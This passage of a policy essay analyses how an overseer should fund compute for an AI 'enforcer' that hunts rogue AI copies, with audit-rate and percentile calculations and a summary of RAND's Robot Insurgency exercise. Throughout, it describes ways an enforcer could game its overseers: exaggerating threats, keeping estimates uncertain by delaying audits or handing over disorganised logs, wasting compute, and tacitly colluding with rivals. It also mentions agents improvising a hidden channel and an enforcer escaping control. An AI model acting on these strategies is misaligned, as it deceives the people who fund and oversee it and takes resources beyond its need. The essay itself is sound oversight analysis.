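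In Das and colleagues' model, the auditor can safely concentrate on the largest claims because audits never harm an honest applicant. When audits are imperfect, a budget-holder should still check large claims most often but reserve some audits for networks where the enforcer has reported nothing. Rewarding an enforcer for each incident it reports would be a mistake, for the same reason the bonus failed in the simulations.

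It is uncertain how much of this applies to current models. Zhang and colleagues also tested five real language models, which nearly always picked the most profitable report when the researchers listed the payoff of each option. The models adapted much less when they had only a description of the audit rule. Training over many rounds might teach an enforcer to pick the most profitable report without anyone listing the payoffs.

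### Loosening the tie between threat reports and compute

A fixed base gives the enforcer the same amount of compute whatever it reports, but this removes the reward for exaggeration only until the budget-holder sets the base again. If that happens every five years, a successful exaggeration brings the enforcer 1,200 a year, or 6,000 over the whole period. With a maximum penalty of one year's honest budget, the required audit rate rises from a third to 71 percent. The budget-holder should therefore concentrate its audits on the years when it sets the base.

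The budget-holder can set aside extra compute in case the threat grows suddenly. A third party releases this reserve when independent evidence supports the enforcer's request. Delay is the obvious weakness. If rogue copies double every three days and the third party takes two weeks to decide, there will be about 25 times as many by the time the compute arrives. The third party could release a small part at once and the rest after checking, but then an enforcer could get the small part as often as it liked by raising alarms.

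The enforcer's vendor and the third party might also collude. *Contracts Offered by Bureaucrats* (Khalil, Kim and Lawarrée, 2013) analyzes a funder that cannot see what an agent produces and relies on an official to monitor the agent. If payment depends on the official's report, the official and the agent can agree on whichever report pays most and split the proceeds. In their model, the funder's best defense is a form of fixed budget, because the two then gain nothing by agreeing on a false report. A reserve adds flexibility but gives up some of that protection.

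Expiring grants prevent an old threat estimate from justifying a budget forever, but they encourage waste near the deadline. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, found that American federal agencies spent 4.9 times as much on procurement in the last week of the year as in an average week, and that the information technology projects bought that week were of much lower quality. Khalil and colleagues cite a Defense Department audit that faulted 74 of 75 purchases scheduled for the end of the 2004 fiscal year. The audit also found that the department had "parked" $2 billion of unspent money in a special account, apparently out of sight of Congress.

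An AI enforcer could use up spare compute by repeating searches it has already made, far more easily than an agency can spend spare money. Using its whole allocation is therefore no evidence that it needed that much. Repeated searches might also produce more false alarms and strengthen the case for the next grant.

Liebman and Mahoney propose letting agencies carry unspent funds into the next year and stopping legislators from treating the leftover money as a reason to cut future budgets. According to Chicago Booth, the Justice Department has had special authority since 1992 to carry over unused technology funds, up to 4 percent of annual revenue. Its year-end technology spending is lower than at other agencies, with no drop in quality. An earlier version of the study, Liebman and Mahoney (2013), used a model of agency spending to estimate that carrying funds over could improve welfare by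 up to 13 percent, but the direct evidence comes from a single department.

The promise not to cut future budgets would be hard to keep, because unspent compute is some of the best evidence that an enforcer has too much. Unlike money, unused processor time can't be stored, so the enforcer would carry over credits instead. If many users tried to redeem their credits during the same attack, there might not be enough machines. A low cap like the Justice Department's would limit that risk and keep an enforcer from building up a large, unmonitored claim on compute.

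Stricter accounting can lead to a larger budget. In the model by Khalil and colleagues, the funder keeps the budget down partly because officials can divert unspent money to goals of their own, so accountability that makes diversion harder can lead the funder to give them more. An enforcer that wanted compute for legitimate patrols could get a larger budget in the same way by letting others meter how it used that compute.

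Rival enforcers may expose each other's exaggerations, but they may also gain more by keeping quiet. In the patrol example, two equal rivals that both overstate the need by 20 percent get 1,800 each. Suppose one exposes the other and wins the entire honest budget of 2,400 for a year, after which they go back to splitting it equally. The one that exposed its rival gains 600 in the first year and loses 600 in every later year. If it gives each year's compute more than half the weight of the previous year's, it does better to go on colluding, which requires no explicit agreement.

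A budget-holder could break this arrangement by giving the whole budget for several years to whichever enforcer exposes the other's exaggeration. But then no rival would be left to check the winner. Blocking messages between the two enforcers would help less than it seems, because they can collude without messages, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face improvised a channel anyway.

Giving rivals the power to punish each other looks even less promising. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested language models in a game where players contribute to a common pool and can pay to punish others. The option to punish sustains cooperation among humans, but it did not increase cooperation among models of any size tested. Some models punished the most generous players instead of the least generous. The largest tested, with 32 billion parameters, tended to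 choose the right targets, so stronger models might do better.

### Granting compute before anyone can check the claim

Some requests will come too fast for a full assessment. The budget-holder can then ask how much worse it is to give too little than to give too much. In the earlier case, an enforcer claims 400 rogue instances and the corrected estimate is 200, with a standard error of 37. Suppose budgeting for one instance too few does nine times as much harm as budgeting for one too many.

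The budget-holder can consider each further instance in turn. Paying to deal with it avoids a loss of 9 if the threat turns out to be that large, and wastes 1 if it does not. Paying is worthwhile as long as the chance of needing that capacity is above one in ten. The chance falls to one in ten at the 90th percentile of the estimate, which is 200 + 1.28 × 37, or about 247 instances. In general, the right percentile is the cost of underfunding divided by the sum of the two costs:

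| Cost of underfunding relative to overfunding | Percentile to fund | Instances covered |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50th | 200 |
| 3 times | 75th | 225 |
| 9 times | 90th | 247 |
| 99 times | 99th | 286 |

To justify funding for all 400 on this estimate, underfunding would have to be about 30 million times as costly as overfunding. (These figures assume that the uncertainty follows a normal, bell-shaped curve.)

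The margin of 47 instances should be added only once. A cautious enforcer might report 247 because it has already allowed for the consequences of being wrong. If the budget-holder mistook this for a middle estimate and added its own 47, it would fund 294. The budget-holder should ask the enforcer for the figure that is as likely to be too high as too low, then add the margin itself.

If nobody has assessed the request, the budget-holder can use the enforcer's record instead. Suppose past audits confirmed half of what it claimed on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between reports. A claim of 400 instances then suggests a true figure of 200, with a standard deviation of 80 and a 90th percentile of about 303. The budget-holder could grant compute for 303 instances for a month and cut it to 247 when the assessment arrives. A new enforcer has no such record, so any correction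 to its claim would be largely a guess.

The percentile rule has the side effect of rewarding an enforcer when the budget-holder is uncertain. In this example, the enforcer gets compute for 56 more instances because the budget-holder knows less. An enforcer that understood the rule could delay an audit or hand over disorganized logs to keep the estimate uncertain. The budget-holder could respond by funding a lower percentile whenever the enforcer is responsible for the missing evidence. It should not do so when the evidence is missing for other reasons, such as a rogue system destroying the logs.

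### When extra compute adds to the danger

The rule so far counts only waste as the harm from overfunding, but an enforcer with advanced hacking skills and spare compute may become dangerous if it escapes human control or somebody steals it. Suppose each surplus unit causes a loss of 1 from waste and 2 from added risk. Underfunding is then only three times as bad as overfunding, and the budget-holder should fund the 75th percentile, or 225 instances. If the loss from added risk is 8, the two errors are equally bad and the margin disappears. If it is higher still, the budget-holder should fund less than its best estimate of the threat.

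Too little compute can be dangerous for a similar reason. Vermeer suggested that ample compute might let a restrained "hunter" beat an unrestrained opponent, so an enforcer with too little might win only if people loosened its restraints. The danger of too much compute may grow in jumps, for instance once the enforcer has enough to train a stronger successor. A firm cap just below the jump then makes more sense than a budget set at a percentile. Overfunding is less dangerous if people outside the enforcer's control can see how the compute is used and switch it off.

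The standard error of 37 does not account for rogue systems that neither search could detect. If the budget-holder thinks there is a one-in-five chance that 100 such systems exist, the 90th percentile rises from 247 to about 301. The budget-holder cannot get that probability from the searches, and an enforcer that wanted more compute would have a strong incentive to suggest a high one.

Extreme losses make the calculation even more fragile. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000,000, and extra compute would remove a tenth of its probability. If the probability is one in 1,000, the compute is worth 100. If it is one in 100,000, the compute is worth 1. Nobody can measure probabilities that small by counting past cases, so an enforcer could make the compute look a hundred times more valuable by claiming the higher probability, without altering any data. The budget-holder shouldn't dismiss the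 catastrophe for that reason, but it can question whether the extra compute would reduce the risk, which is easier to test. It can also ask whether backups or better security would reduce the risk more for the same money.

### What decision-makers lacked in RAND's exercise

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise shows how hard it might be to make such judgments during an attack. RAND ran the two-hour exercise four times, beginning in spring 2025, with 50 participants in all, 17 of them current or former American government officials. Participants played senior officials advising the president after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first they did not know who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

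The participants' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for aggression around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. They could not easily do both. An AI enforcer might be the quickest source of an answer, but it would have a conflict of interest, because it would get more compute by blaming a rogue AI than by blaming a foreign army. A budget-holder should therefore get a second opinion on both who is behind an attack and how large it is.

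Participants also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them toward more aggressive responses, even disruptive ones. An enforcer that wanted a larger budget could then decline to rule out another attack, with much the same result as inventing one. The officials would have had trouble checking, since they expected to depend on the owners and operators of the affected networks for information about the AI's behavior.

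They did not know which infrastructure was most vulnerable, or whether the government could shut down particular systems without shutting down all of them. They also wanted a response plan written before the crisis, backups for essential services and a way to counterattack. One group pointed out that a rogue AI might have compromised ordinary communications, so officials would need a separate channel they could trust.

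This was a role-playing exercise with an invented attack, and it did not include an AI enforcer or a compute budget. It is better evidence of what officials would ask for than of what would work, but much of what they asked for does not depend on an enforcer's estimate. The participants looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible for the attack, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised. A budget-holder could pay for stronger defenses, backups and trusted communications in advance, and would then depend less on an enforcer's request for emergency compute that nobody had time to check.
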